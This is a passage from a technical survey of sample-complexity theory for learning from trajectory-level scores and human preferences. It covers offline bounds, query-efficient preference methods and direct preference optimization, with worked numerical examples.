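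Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, reach the opposite conclusion for returns that are sums of step-wise rewards. They fit a reward function to recorded scores by least squares and prove that it predicts the expected return of any policy to within about

√(C·d·H³/n)

where n is the number of trajectories, d is the logarithm of the size of the reward class and C is now the policy's per-step concentrability.

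The two results are compatible because they assume different things about the data. Jia and colleagues assume that the trajectories come from a Markov policy, which chooses each action from the current state alone. Zhan and colleagues allow any distribution over trajectories, and in their example for rewards that are sums, the last action always differs from the one before. The difficulty comes from this pattern, not from a mismatch between the two sides of a pair. They allow the sides to have different distributions, but the example uses the same one for both. A Markov policy cannot produce this pattern in a problem with a single state, because the state doesn't record the previous action. If such a policy chose between a and b with equal probability at each step, a quarter of the trajectories would end in a, a and a quarter in b, b. Their returns of 2 and 0 would soon show which action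 earns the reward.

The proof generalizes this observation. Let g be the difference between the fitted reward and the true one at each step. A good fit only ensures that g sums to almost zero along recorded trajectories, so in principle a later error could cancel a large early one. But under a Markov policy, what happens after a state is independent of how the agent got there. If the early part of the sum varied among trajectories that reach a state s, the later part could not always compensate, and the totals would vary too. For any state s that appears often in the data, the later part must therefore be close to some constant c(s), and the early part close to −c(s).

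An ordinary step from s to s′ therefore has an error of about c(s) − c(s′). Along a new trajectory these errors cancel from one step to the next, even if the data never contained that combination of steps. The new policy only has to avoid states and steps that are rare in the data, and per-step coverage ensures that it mostly does. The learner may never recover the individual rewards. In the trap example, it could not determine whether the first step earns 0.20 or nothing, because moving reward from one step to the next leaves the totals unchanged.

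Jia and colleagues conclude that any ordinary offline algorithm can learn from whole-trajectory scores. The learner fits a reward function on half of the data, uses it to label the other half with rewards, and runs the algorithm on that labelled half. Because the fitted rewards stay fixed while the algorithm picks its policy, the guarantee requires data that cover every policy it might pick. A pessimistic version that fits a separate reward function for each policy requires coverage of only the best policy.

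The result also holds for comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model. If returns lie between 0 and V, the error is larger by a factor of V·e^(2V), so matching the original error takes V²·e^(4V) times as many comparisons, or about 12 billion times as many for V = 5. Jia and colleagues call an exponential dependence on V a fundamental feature of the model, though other proofs achieve smaller exponents than this one.

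Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem offers little for language models that generate text token by token. The state before the last token already identifies almost the whole trajectory, so per-step concentrability is about as large as per-trajectory concentrability. The theorem helps when many different pasts lead to the same state, as in video games or robot control.

### OPAC and the price of a single score

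Ren and Xie's algorithm OPAC, from *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), chooses rewards and values together, as the online method does, but with pessimism in place of optimism. It starts from a policy that picks actions at random and repeats two steps:

1. Find the value function and the reward function that minimise the policy's estimated lead over the recorded behaviour, plus a weight β times the sum of the Bellman loss and the reward loss.
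2. Make actions with a high value under that value function more likely.

After K rounds, OPAC picks one of its K policies at random and follows it. Its data must come from a Markov policy and cover the best policy at each step. When the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, so that returns can be as large as H, Ren and Xie prove that about H⁴C/ε² trajectories are enough if K is at least the number of trajectories. They also prove that any algorithm needs at least order H⁴/ε² trajectories in the worst case. If returns are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, these bounds become H²C/ε² and H²/ε².

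For step-wise rewards, the best known lower bound they cite is H³/ε² on the first scale, so replacing H rewards with one score adds a factor of H. The next table gives the bounds on both scales.

| Setting | Returns in [0, 1] | Returns in [0, H] |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring, step-wise rewards | C·d·H²/ε² | C·d·H⁴/ε² |
| Exploring, one score, Chen, Jia and colleagues | C·d·H³/ε² | C·d·H⁵/ε² |
| The same with deterministic transitions | C′·d·H⁴/ε² | C′·d·H⁶/ε² |
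| Fixed data, one score, Jia and colleagues | C·d·H³/ε² | C·d·H⁵/ε² |
| Fixed data, one score, OPAC | C·H²/ε² | C·H⁴/ε² |
| Fixed data, one score, lower bound | H²/ε² | H⁴/ε² |
| Fixed data, step-wise rewards, lower bound | H/ε² | H³/ε² |

C is coverability in the exploration rows and per-step concentrability in the others. The OPAC row omits the size of the function classes. When returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, OPAC's assumptions limit each step's reward to 1/H. Jia and colleagues allow a single step to earn the whole return, so their slightly weaker bound covers more problems.

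The lower bound for single scores comes from a simple environment with deterministic transitions, one state per step, two actions and C at most 2. Ren and Xie conclude that the extra factor comes purely from compressing H rewards into one number, not from exploration or random transitions. The noise in that number matters too. Their theorem only requires scores to lie between 0 and H and to be right on average, which allows a score that is always either 0 or H. For H = 20, such a score can have a standard deviation of 10, whereas the sum of 20 independent rewards of 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of at most about 2.2.

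In a chain of this kind, with randomly chosen actions in the data, standard variance calculations give the following numbers of trajectories for an error of one tenth of the return range, apart from constants:

| Feedback | Order, returns in [0, H] | H = 20, ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A noisy reward at every step | H²/ε² | 100 |
| The sum of those rewards | H³/ε² | 2,000 |
| A score that is either 0 or H | H⁴/ε² | 40,000 |

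Adding up the rewards increases the data needed by a factor of 20 here, and the coarse score increases it by another factor of 20. How much data human scores require therefore depends on how consistently people use the scale. A person whose scores are often off by a third of the range is closer to the last row.

OPAC also works with comparisons if the Bradley–Terry loss replaces the squared reward loss. For the standard logistic link, the number of comparisons depends on H and C as before, multiplied by about 1 + 2κ, which is a smaller factor than the κ² in FREEHAND's bound. Ren and Xie say that the dependence on the horizon carries over, but they treat the link function as fixed. With returns of up to H = 20, 1 + 2κ is about 10⁹.

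### Tasks that succeed only if every step does

So far, the return has been a sum. In many tasks one mistake ruins everything, and the outcome is the product of H marks that are each 0 or 1. Ren and Xie prove that with such outcomes a learner may need on the order of 2^H recorded trajectories, even if the transitions are deterministic and the per-step concentrability is at most 2. With n trajectories, the worst-case expected shortfall is at least

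¼ · (1 − n · 2^(1−H))

To get below 1/8, n must exceed 2^(H−2), which is 262,144 for H = 20.

A combination lock with 20 two-way switches shows why learning from one judgement per trajectory can take so much data. Only about one random setting in a million opens the lock, and every failure looks the same whether one switch was wrong or all of them. If each switch clicked when it was right, a single attempt would reveal the whole combination, because any switch that didn't click belongs in the other position.

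The lock is consistent with the results for sums. Its outcome becomes a sum of per-step rewards if the state also records whether every switch so far was right, with a final reward of 1 if they all were. But random settings get every switch before the last one right only about once in 500,000 attempts, so the data still contain almost no successes, and per-step concentrability is exponential as well.

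Ren and Xie also use two coefficients to describe combinations of rewards that remain learnable. The first measures how much the outcome hides differences between reward functions, and the second measures how much a generalised Bellman equation hides them. The number of trajectories needed grows in proportion to these coefficients. For the lock, the first coefficient is at least H · 2^(H−1), or about 10 million at H = 20. This coefficient can be infinite for an ordinary sum if the reward class allows a constant to move from one step to another. The general theorem therefore does not replace the one for sums.

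These results bear on a dispute about how to train language models to solve mathematical problems. According to Ren and Xie, Lightman and colleagues reported in 2023 that feedback on each step of a solution can work better than feedback on the final outcome. Jia and colleagues suggest that any gap probably comes from the algorithms, because outcome feedback is statistically almost as good as step feedback under standard coverage assumptions. That argument is weak for text, where per-step coverage is no easier to achieve than per-trajectory coverage, and weaker still if a solution counts only when every step is correct. How much this matters depends on the model that generates the data. If the model gets each of 20 steps right with probability 1/2, only about one solution in a million succeeds, but at probability 0.95 about 36% succeed and outcomes carry plenty of information.

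### Recovering step-wise scores by replaying from the middle

A learner that can restart episodes from any point can recover some of the missing detail about individual steps. It takes action a in state s, follows some policy μ to the end of the episode, and averages the outcomes over many repetitions to estimate Q^μ(s, a). Developers of language models use such estimates to score individual steps when a program can check the final answer.

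Jia and colleagues prove that the advantage function A^μ of any policy μ is a valid step-wise reward. A policy's expected total advantage equals its expected return minus that of μ, so the same policy is best under both rewards. If the estimated advantage has mean squared error e, the learned policy's expected return falls short of the best by at most about 2H√(C·e), plus any error from the planning algorithm. Here C is the concentrability, over all policies, of the data used to fit the estimate.

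Using Q^μ as the reward can lead to the wrong policy. Suppose a first action x earns only an immediate reward of 0.5, while y earns only a reward of 0.4 at the second step. Summing Q-values gives 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 for x and 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 for y, because y's reward is counted twice, so the agent prefers y although x is better. Advantages favour x in this example. If μ chooses x and y with equal probability, their advantages are +0.05 and −0.05, and the second step adds nothing to either.

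Replaying requires many extra episodes, each of which must be scored. This takes little effort when a program does the scoring, but a lot when a person does. The learner must also be able to reset the environment, which rules out most physical robots. Finally, μ must sometimes succeed. In the combination lock example, a μ that sets switches at random almost never opens the lock from an early position, so the estimates for the first switches would nearly always be zero, whether the switches were right or wrong.

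## Reducing the number of questions put to people

PbOP and most of the other exploration methods require a human answer in every episode. This is wasteful when episodes come from a simulator, because human answers cost far more than simulated episodes. Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, point out that PEBBLE learns complex tasks from only hundreds or thousands of answers, but uses about a million steps in the environment.

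Theory can separate the number of questions put to people from the number of episodes because people's preferences are often simpler than the environment. A delivery robot may have to learn thousands of streets, but its owner may care only about travel time, damage and fuel. Ideally, the number of episodes would depend on the streets, while the number of questions would depend only on those three things.

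### The preference-to-reward interface

Wang and colleagues place a program between people and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm. The algorithm runs as if rewards were visible, and the program, called the preference-to-reward interface, supplies them. It begins with every reward function in the class and one fixed trajectory τ₀, produced by a random policy. When the algorithm needs a reward for a trajectory τ, the interface does the following:

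1. If it has labelled τ before, it returns the same label.
2. Otherwise, it calculates r(τ) − r(τ₀) under every reward function it still holds. If all the results lie within a tolerance g of each other, it returns any one of them and asks nobody.
3. If they differ by more than g, people compare τ with τ₀ m times. The interface converts the share of answers favouring τ into a difference in return by inverting the link function. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a share of 73% becomes a label of 1.
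4. The interface then discards every reward function whose squared errors on the labels from step 3 add up to more than g²/16.

Suppose the reward is linear, and people have compared τ₀ with one delivery that took longer and another that caused more damage. The interface can then label most mixtures of delay and damage without asking anyone. It puts another question to people if a trajectory is so extreme that small errors in the weights add up to more than g.

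The eluder dimension limits how often step 3 can happen. If two remaining functions disagree about τ by more than g, at least one is wrong by more than g/2, although both fit all earlier labels. This can happen for at most d̄ trajectories, where d̄ is the eluder dimension of the reward class when any constant can be added to each function. For d linear features, d̄ is about d, up to a logarithmic factor. To keep label errors from accumulating, each label must be accurate to about g/√d̄, so each label takes on the order of κ²d̄/g² answers.

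The largest allowable g depends on the base algorithm. An algorithm is g(ε)-robust if it still finds an ε-optimal policy, in the same number of episodes, when every reward it receives is wrong by up to g(ε). For a table of states, g(ε) = ε/(4H) is small enough. Errors of that size at each step change any policy's return by at most ε/4, so a policy within ε/2 of the best under the wrong rewards is within ε of the best under the true ones.

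The theorem states that adding the interface leaves the number of episodes unchanged and requires on the order of

κ²d̄²/g(ε)² comparisons

Wang and colleagues write α for the smallest slope of the link function, which is 1/κ, so their formula reads d̄²/(α²g(ε)²).

As an example, take H = 20, rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, and an error of ε = 2 on a return of up to 20. The reward is linear in ten features, and people compare single actions by their immediate reward, so κ is 5.1 and g is 0.025. Apart from constants and logarithms, the counts are:

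| Environment | Episodes | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| 60 states, 2 actions | 240,000 | 4.2 million |
| 1 million states, 10 actions | 20 billion | 4.2 million |

The number of answers needed stays the same as the environment grows, but it is large. The answers cover only about ten state–action pairs, each compared with the same fixed pair about 416,000 times. The proof requires these answers to be independent, but a person asked the same question again will mostly repeat the first answer, so the method would need a huge number of raters with the same preferences.

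### Is preference feedback hardly harder than reward?

Wang and colleagues conclude that RLHF is not much harder than standard reinforcement learning. Their theorem supports this under three conditions, each of which can fail.

The link function must be known and have a slope of at least 1/κ everywhere, since otherwise the best policy may be impossible to identify. Even with a known link function, if people compare whole trajectories with returns of up to 20, κ is about 5 × 10⁸. For one suitable base algorithm, the bound κ²d³/ε² is then about 6 × 10¹⁹ answers with ten features (d = 10) and ε = 2. Wang and colleagues conjecture that a local measure of the slope could replace this worst-case measure.

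The eluder dimension must also be small. It is small for linear rewards, but can be exponentially large even for a single ReLU unit. For a general class, allowing an added constant can weaken the bound on the number of answers, because the known bound on d̄ grows like 1/g, which changes the 1/g² factor in the number of answers to 1/g⁴.

Finally, the base algorithm must suit the feedback. Standard algorithms need a reward at every step, so people would have to compare single actions by immediate reward. Experiments by Knox and colleagues suggest that people do not naturally judge this way. If people compare whole trajectories, the base algorithm must learn from one score per trajectory. The interface then adds no episodes, but learning from one score per trajectory can take H times as many episodes as learning from a reward at every step, or exponentially more in bad cases.

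The number of answers can also depend on the environment through the algorithm's robustness. GOLF, an algorithm for general function classes, tolerates errors of order ε/(H√b), where b is the environment's Bellman eluder dimension, so the theorem gives κ²d̄²bH²/ε² answers. Wang and colleagues show that any algorithm that needs K episodes can be made 1/K-robust, but the number of answers then grows like K², which defeats the aim of asking people fewer questions.

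### Collecting trajectories before asking

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, finish exploring before anyone answers a question. Their algorithm, REGIME, has four steps:

1. The agent explores without any reward until it can predict the transitions well. It then uses this model to choose N pairs of policies, runs each policy once and stores the trajectories.
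2. People compare the two trajectories in each pair.
3. The program fits a linear reward to the answers by maximum likelihood.
4. The program computes the best policy for that reward.

The program chooses the pairs in step 1 without needing any answers. For each candidate pair, it predicts the average features of both policies and measures how poorly the pairs chosen so far cover the difference in those features. It adds the pair with the poorest coverage to the list and repeats. For example, if the chosen pairs differ mostly in travel time, the next pair will differ in damage.

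This rule also explains why the number of answers depends only on the reward. Each choice makes its own direction better covered, so the squared uncertainties of the N chosen pairs add up to only about d, up to logarithms. Since the program always picks the most uncertain pair, after N choices no pair of policies has an uncertainty above about √(d/N). The fitted reward misjudges the difference between two policies by at most about κ√d times their uncertainty, or κd/√N. Setting this equal to ε gives

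N of order κ²d²/ε²

States and transitions matter only for predicting the average features, and the agent can learn those from episodes that nobody judges.

For a table of states, leaving out powers of H, the algorithm of Pacchiano and colleagues needs (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε² episodes and the same number of answers. REGIME needs as many episodes but only κ²d²/ε² answers. With 1,000 states, ten actions, ten features and returns in [0, 1], REGIME needs 2,600/ε² answers, while the algorithm of Pacchiano and colleagues needs 100 million/ε². However, the omitted powers of H are large. If the features and weights at each step have length at most 1, the full bound on the number of answers contains H⁵, which is 3.2 million at H = 20.

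With REGIME, people can answer all the questions in parallel, and the same trajectories can be reused for any other goal that is linear in the same features. With the interface, training has to pause about d̄ times. However, REGIME explores everything the features can express, including behaviour that a few early answers would have ruled out, and nothing limits its regret while it explores.

Its main weakness is computational. Like PbOP, it searches over all pairs of policies, and working backwards from the last step doesn't shorten the search. No efficient method is known, even for small tabular problems.

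### Random noise in place of bonuses

*Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* removes this obstacle for linear Markov decision processes. In each episode, Wu and Sun's algorithm fits the reward weights by maximum likelihood and adds Gaussian noise to them, with more noise in directions that past comparisons have rarely tested. Because the noisy weights still define a reward for each step, the agent can compute Q-values backwards with standard least squares. The algorithm also adds noise to these Q-value estimates and assumes the highest possible future value for states and actions whose features are still unfamiliar.

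The noise replaces the bonus used in optimistic methods. It inflates the estimated value of unfamiliar behaviour often enough that the agent tries it. The agent then runs the policy with the highest noisy Q-values and the policy from the previous episode. Wu and Sun suggest this pairing for practical systems too, because two trajectories from the same policy become more alike as the policy converges.

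The program also uses randomness to decide whether to ask a person. It draws two reward functions from the same Gaussian distribution, calculates the difference in return between the two trajectories under each, and measures the gap between the two results. It averages this gap over many draws and asks only if the average exceeds a threshold q. This is much easier than searching for the two most different reward functions that fit the data.

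With rewards in [0, 1] at each step and trajectory features of length at most 1, the regret after K episodes is, up to logarithms, at most

qK√d + d³H^(5/2)γ√K + d^(17/2)H^(11/2)γ³

and the number of questions is at most of order d⁴γ⁴/q². Here γ = √(κ + B²), where B limits the length of the reward weights. A higher threshold saves questions but lets more mistakes through. If q = K^(−β) for some β between 0 and 1/2, regret grows like K^(1−β) and the number of questions like K^(2β).

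Over a million episodes, ignoring all other factors, β = 1/4 gives 1,000 questions and an average shortfall of 0.03, while β = 1/2 gives a million questions and a shortfall of 0.001. An average shortfall of ε thus requires on the order of 1/ε² questions, however long the agent runs. No algorithm can improve on this trade-off in K. As Wu and Sun note, Sekhari and colleagues proved in 2023 that any method guaranteeing regret of order K^(1−β) needs on the order of K^(2β) questions in some problems, even when H = 1.

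This was the first method for learning from comparisons with both a worst-case regret bound of order √K and a polynomial running time. With the Bradley–Terry model, the computation in each episode is polynomial in d, H and the number of actions. However, the bound is far too loose for planning experiments. For d = 10 and H = 20, its last term is about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ even without the factor γ³. For nonlinear function classes, Wu and Sun use Thompson sampling with a similar rule for deciding when to ask. The trade-off is the same, but the guarantee is Bayesian, and sampling from the exact distribution is usually infeasible.

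### When the questions can stop

In all the bounds so far, higher accuracy requires more answers. Kong and Yang avoid this by assuming that each action is either good (reward 1) or bad (reward 0), and that a person who rates it is right with probability greater than 1/2 + Δ. Once the learner has estimated the probability of a "good" rating to within Δ everywhere, each estimate is on the same side of 1/2 as the true probability, so rounding it to 0 or 1 gives the exact reward and no further ratings are needed.

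Like REGIME, their algorithm explores without rewards first. For each of the H steps, it then selects the recorded state–action pairs about which the functions in its class disagree most, and people can rate them all in one batch. The number of ratings is of order

H·d²/Δ²

for a linear or generalised linear model of the ratings, whatever the value of ε. For d = 10, H = 20 and people who are right at least 80% of the time, this is about 22,000. If they may be right only 55% of the time, it is 800,000. In a small simulation, the method needed about 70 ratings for an error of 0.02, while choosing questions without regard to how informative they were took about 200.

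The assumption about Δ is strong because it must hold for every state and action. If a robot's grip can vary continuously from firm to loose and people's ratings change gradually with it, some grip will get "good" exactly half the time, so no positive Δ satisfies the assumption. Kong and Yang describe a version that assumes a weaker condition on the noise. The ratings must also reflect immediate reward, whereas TAMER and COACH treat them as judgements of long-term consequences.

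Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, obtain a similar result for comparisons with H = 1. They assume that, for every prompt, every suboptimal answer is worse than the best by at least Δ. Their program asks for a comparison only when its uncertainty about a pair of answers exceeds a threshold proportional to Δ/√d. After about d²/Δ² questions, no pair exceeds the threshold again, so the program stops asking. But when a prompt has 10^2,500 possible answers, some suboptimal answer will almost certainly be very nearly as good as the best, so Δ may be tiny.

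A practical version may still be useful. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on a data set of 62,000 comparisons, using about half of the human labels and the model's own predictions for the rest. The model's average benchmark score was 0.35 percentage points higher than with all the labels. Leaving out half of the labels evidently did little harm, though the gain is too small to show that fewer labels are better.

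### Which comparisons to ask about

"D-optimal" design, a common rule from the statistical theory of experiments, chooses the comparisons that most reduce the volume of the region where the true weights may lie. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* applies this rule to trajectories. The agent collects pairs until they would provide a fixed fraction more information, as measured by this volume, and then picks the most informative ones for people to compare. It stops asking once the chosen comparisons provide as much information as asking about every pair once. The number of batches grows only with d and the logarithm of K, so people can work in parallel.

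A simpler version that asks about every pair finds an ε-optimal policy with about κd³/ε² comparisons, which is only linear in κ. It can use any efficient reinforcement-learning algorithm suited to the environment. The batched version has a guaranteed limit on regret, but in the worst case it may still need about K questions. When balancing a pole on a simulated cart, the batched version performed slightly better than the version that asked every time and used far fewer questions. However, the rater was simulated and the task was easy.

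Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that such designs consider only the size of the uncertainty and ignore whether it leaves the better answer in doubt. Suppose current estimates put the reward of answer A minus that of B between 0.5 and 2.5, and the reward of C minus that of D between −0.1 and 0.2. A rule that reduces the largest uncertainty selects A and B for comparison, although A is already clearly better. Zhao and Jun would compare C and D. Their design divides each pair's uncertainty by the size of its true difference in reward, which the algorithm has to estimate as it runs, and tries to make the largest of these ratios small.

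This gives the first bound for the problem that adapts to how close to tied the comparisons in a particular data set are. For the logistic link, the bound's main term is within a constant factor of the best possible, though the constant depends on how large the differences can be. The algorithms also needed fewer labels than existing ones on real preference data.

The goal there is to predict the winner of every pair in a fixed pool. Learning a good policy may not require this, since choosing the wrong side of a near tie loses little reward. When outcomes depend on chance, the learner also has to know how large the clear differences are. This may partly explain why PEBBLE's focus on near ties helped on some robot tasks and not on others. Zhao and Jun argue, however, that a reward model should do more than identify the best answer, because training also uses its ranking of the rest. *OPRIDE*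 instead chooses questions by their effect on the estimated value of policies, to avoid asking about states that the best policy never visits.

### The methods compared

The next table leaves out constants, logarithms, powers of H, limits on the lengths of weights, and terms that matter less as ε shrinks. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step, and d is the number of features. For Wu and Sun, ε is the average shortfall per episode, and κ is assumed to be larger than B².

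| Method | Feedback and main assumptions | Episodes | Answers | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface, Wang and colleagues | Comparisons of single actions; known link; table of states | SA/ε² | κ²d²/ε² | Polynomial |
| REGIME, Zhan and colleagues | Comparisons of trajectories; table of states | (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε² | κ²d²/ε² | No efficient search known |
| REGIME for linear transitions | Comparisons of trajectories | (d⁶ + κ²d²)/ε² | κ²d²/ε² | No efficient search known |
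| Wu and Sun | Comparisons of trajectories; linear transitions | κd⁶/ε² | κ²d⁵/ε² | Polynomial |
| *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, simpler version | Comparisons of trajectories; a base algorithm that can solve the environment | κd³/ε², plus those of the base algorithm | κd³/ε² | Polynomial if the base algorithm is |
| Kong and Yang | Good/bad ratings of actions; margin Δ; table of states | SA/ε² | d²/Δ² | Standard regression and planning |
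| Ji and colleagues | Comparisons with H = 1; gap Δ | No fixed number | d²/Δ² | Search over all answers to each prompt |
| Zhao and Jun | Comparisons from a fixed pool; no exact ties | None | Depends on the closest ties | A greedy version is cheap |

In the row for Wu and Sun, the agent asks at most one question per episode, but if κ is larger than d, the bound on answers exceeds the bound on episodes. The theorem then guarantees no saving in questions by the time the agent first reaches an average shortfall of ε. The saving comes later, when the agent keeps running but asks almost no more questions.

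## Training the policy directly and keeping it close to a reference

Most of the methods so far estimate a reward and then look for a policy that does well under it. Developers of language models can merge these two steps because their objective has a simple exact solution. The objective also penalises the policy for departing from the original model, and this penalty changes how fast regret has to grow.

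### The penalised objective and its solution

Fine-tuning starts from a reference policy π₀, usually a model that has already learned to imitate good answers. For each prompt s, the developer looks for the policy that maximises

J(π) = E[r(s, a)] − β · KL(π, π₀)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(π, π₀) is the average of log(π(a | s)/π₀(a | s)) over answers a drawn from π. The weight β equals 1/η from the section on fixed comparisons. A large β keeps the policy close to the kind of text that people have judged. In practice β is small. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, give the best value for InstructGPT as about 0.01 to 0.02.

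The solution is

π_β(a | s) = π₀(a | s) · e^(r(s, a)/β) / Z(s)

where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve the formula for the reward, which gives r(s, a) = β log(π_β(a | s)/π₀(a | s)) + β log Z(s), and substitute it into the objective. The terms with π₀ cancel, leaving

J(π) = β log Z(s) − β · KL(π, π_β)

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only if π = π_β, so π_β is the unique optimal policy.

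Suppose π₀ gives a good answer with reward 1 in 10% of cases and a poor one with reward 0 in the other 90%.

| β | Probability of the good answer under π_β |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 45% |
| 0.2 | 94% |
| 0.1 | 99.96% |

At β = 0.5, even a learner with the exact reward gives the poor answer more than half the time, because doing so maximizes this objective.

### Direct preference optimization

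Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the formula for the reward in terms of the policy. For two answers to the same prompt, log Z(s) cancels out of the difference in reward. Putting that difference into the maximum-likelihood loss for reward models gives

L(π) = −Σₙ log σ(β log(π(a⁺)/π₀(a⁺)) − β log(π(a⁻)/π₀(a⁻)))

where a⁺ is the answer the person chose in comparison n and a⁻ the one they rejected, both given the prompt. Gradient descent on the recorded comparisons then trains the policy itself. The developer needs no separate reward model and generates no new text during training.

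When β is small, the policy must change a lot to minimize the loss. Suppose people prefer one answer to another 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1. At β = 0.1, the policy must multiply the ratio of the two answers' probabilities by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, to fit this preference.

The closed-form solution holds for any reward and requires no assumption about raters, but it assumes that the policy can take any form, and a neural network may be unable to represent π_β. Cancelling log Z(s) requires two answers to the same prompt and a rater who responds only to the difference in reward. The last step uses the Bradley–Terry model, which makes σ the logistic function, but another known link function could replace the logistic.

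With several steps, the argument needs deterministic transitions. If the objective charges the penalty at every step, its solution satisfies

β log(πₕ(a | s)/π₀(a | s)) = Qₕ(s, a) − Vₕ(s)

where Q and V now include the penalties still to come. When each action leads to exactly one next state, Q is the reward plus the value of that state. Summed along a trajectory, the values cancel from one step to the next, leaving r(τ) − V₁(s₁). The starting value is the same for two trajectories from the same start, so the DPO loss works as before. This covers a language model that writes token by token. When transitions are random, each step also leaves the difference between the value of the state that occurred and the average value of the states that could have, and the policy's probabilities contain no trace of that luck.

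For example, the gamble from the section on exploration has a one-in-five chance of a return of 10. Its average return is twice that of the safe action, so the true solution makes it more likely than under π₀. But it wins only 42% of comparisons, so DPO makes it less likely. This problem disappears if people judge by regret, as Knox and colleagues argue they tend to, because Q − V is then the quantity they compare. Hejna and colleagues made that assumption when they extended DPO to general Markov decision processes in 2023.

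### Does skipping the reward model save data?

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compare the two routes on N recorded comparisons with H = 1 and rewards in [0, 1]. The reward is linear in d_R features. The policies are log-linear, meaning that the logarithm of each answer's probability is linear in d_P features, apart from a constant for each prompt. If both classes contain the truth and training finds the exact optimum, the shortfalls on the penalised objective are of order

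√(d_R/N) for a reward model followed by policy training, and d_P/(βN) for DPO

leaving out logarithms and factors for how well the data cover the features. The reward's dimension governs the first bound and the policy's dimension the second. With ten reward features, 1,000 policy features, 100,000 comparisons and β = 0.1, the two bounds are 0.01 and 0.1.

If both dimensions equal d, DPO's bound is smaller once N exceeds d/β². Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO does better with large samples and the reward model with small ones, but this is doubtful when the two methods use the same features. Each reward w · φ then corresponds to exactly one policy, proportional to π₀e^(w·φ/β), and the DPO loss of that policy equals the reward model's loss at w. Apart from the limits placed on the weights, both methods pick the same w and produce the same policy. The different powers of N must therefore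 come from the proofs. Wu, Yang and colleagues' result that plain maximum likelihood needs only order 1/ε comparisons under this penalty also suggests this.

The dependence on dimension is more informative. A policy class may need many more features than the reward does when the reward is much simpler than the environment, as with the delivery robot. For this reason, Nika and colleagues extend their bounds to deterministic Markov decision processes, with a penalty on how often the policy visits each state and action. They expect the reward and policy dimensions to differ more in these processes than in a one-step problem.

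Both bounds concern the penalised objective. The shortfall in plain reward can be larger by up to β · KL(π_opt, π₀), where π_opt is the best policy without a penalty. A developer with a reward model can remove this extra term by setting β to zero in the second step. DPO can't do that, because d_P/(βN) grows without limit as β shrinks. The best compromise is β of order √(d_P/N), which gives a shortfall in plain reward of the same order.

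If the true reward differs from the best linear one by up to ε_app, the bound for learning a reward model first gains a term 2ε_app that more data cannot reduce. For DPO, Nika and colleagues prove that the extra term is at most the smaller of 2ε_app and a quantity proportional to β. That quantity vanishes as N grows if β shrinks like 1/√N and the divergence multiplying β stays bounded. However, they assume that the best penalised policy is log-linear. If π₀ is log-linear too, the closed-form solution makes the true reward linear in the policy's features, up to a constant for each prompt. DPO then has the advantage because it uses features that can represent the true reward, which the reward model lacks. A reward model with the same features would not have this approximation error.

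### Random transitions without a reward model

Three methods from one research group work without a reward model even when transitions are random. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang, Wei and Ying, 2024) presents the first, BSAD, which is for small tables of states. BSAD works backwards from the last step and treats each state as a dueling bandit, as Xu and colleagues did. It moves to the previous step as soon as every state has an action that is clearly better than the others. To reach the states it needs, it explores with an artificial bonus for unfamiliar actions.

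In this method, a person compares two batches of M trajectories and always correctly picks the one with the higher average return. Batches help because the action with the higher average return can lose most single comparisons. In one example, action a₁ returns 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise slightly less than 1, while a₂ always returns 1. The average return of a₁ is nearly 1.9, yet a₂ wins 90% of single comparisons. In a batch of seven, a₁ returns 10 at least once with probability 52%, and one such return is enough for its batch to win. In a simulation based on this example, BSAD chose the wrong action with batches of two or four and the right one with larger batches. In general, M of order D²/Δ² is enough, where returns lie between 0 and D and Δ is the smallest loss from any wrong action.

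With probability at least 1 − δ, BSAD finds the exact best policy within about

S·A³·H³·M·log(1/δ)/(g²p²) episodes

where g is the smallest margin above 1/2 by which the best action's batch wins, and p is the highest probability with which any policy reaches the hardest state to reach. No accuracy ε appears, but the bound becomes infinite as g approaches zero. The factor A³ is also worse than the single A in the standard lower bound. The method doesn't require the return to be a sum over steps, only that a single policy be best from every state at every step. Zhang and colleagues argue that judging batches is not much harder than judging single trajectories if the batches are small. But with D = 10 and Δ = 0.5, the general formula suggests batches of around 400.

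Large state spaces need a policy network instead of a table. Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, estimate how the return changes when the network's d weights change. Each update goes as follows:

1. The program shifts all the weights by a small distance μ in a random direction v.
2. The agent runs the old and the shifted policy N times each, giving N pairs of trajectories.
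3. M people compare each pair. The program converts their votes into a difference in return by inverting the link function, then averages over the pairs.
4. The program moves the weights along v in proportion to (d/μ) times that average.

The weights move towards the shifted policy if it did better and away from it if it did worse. Averaged over random directions, these moves follow the gradient of the expected return. The method handles the gamble because it converts votes to returns before averaging over random outcomes, whereas DPO in effect averages first. However, it needs many people to judge the same pair.

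With returns in [0, H], the number of answers needed is of order

d⁸H³/ε⁵

where ε now limits the squared length of the gradient. For ten weights, H = 20 and ε = 0.1, this is 8 × 10¹⁶ answers, before counting a constant that depends on κ. A network has thousands of weights or more, so the theorem shows only that the requirement is polynomial. It also guarantees only a point where the gradient is nearly zero, which may be far from the best policy.

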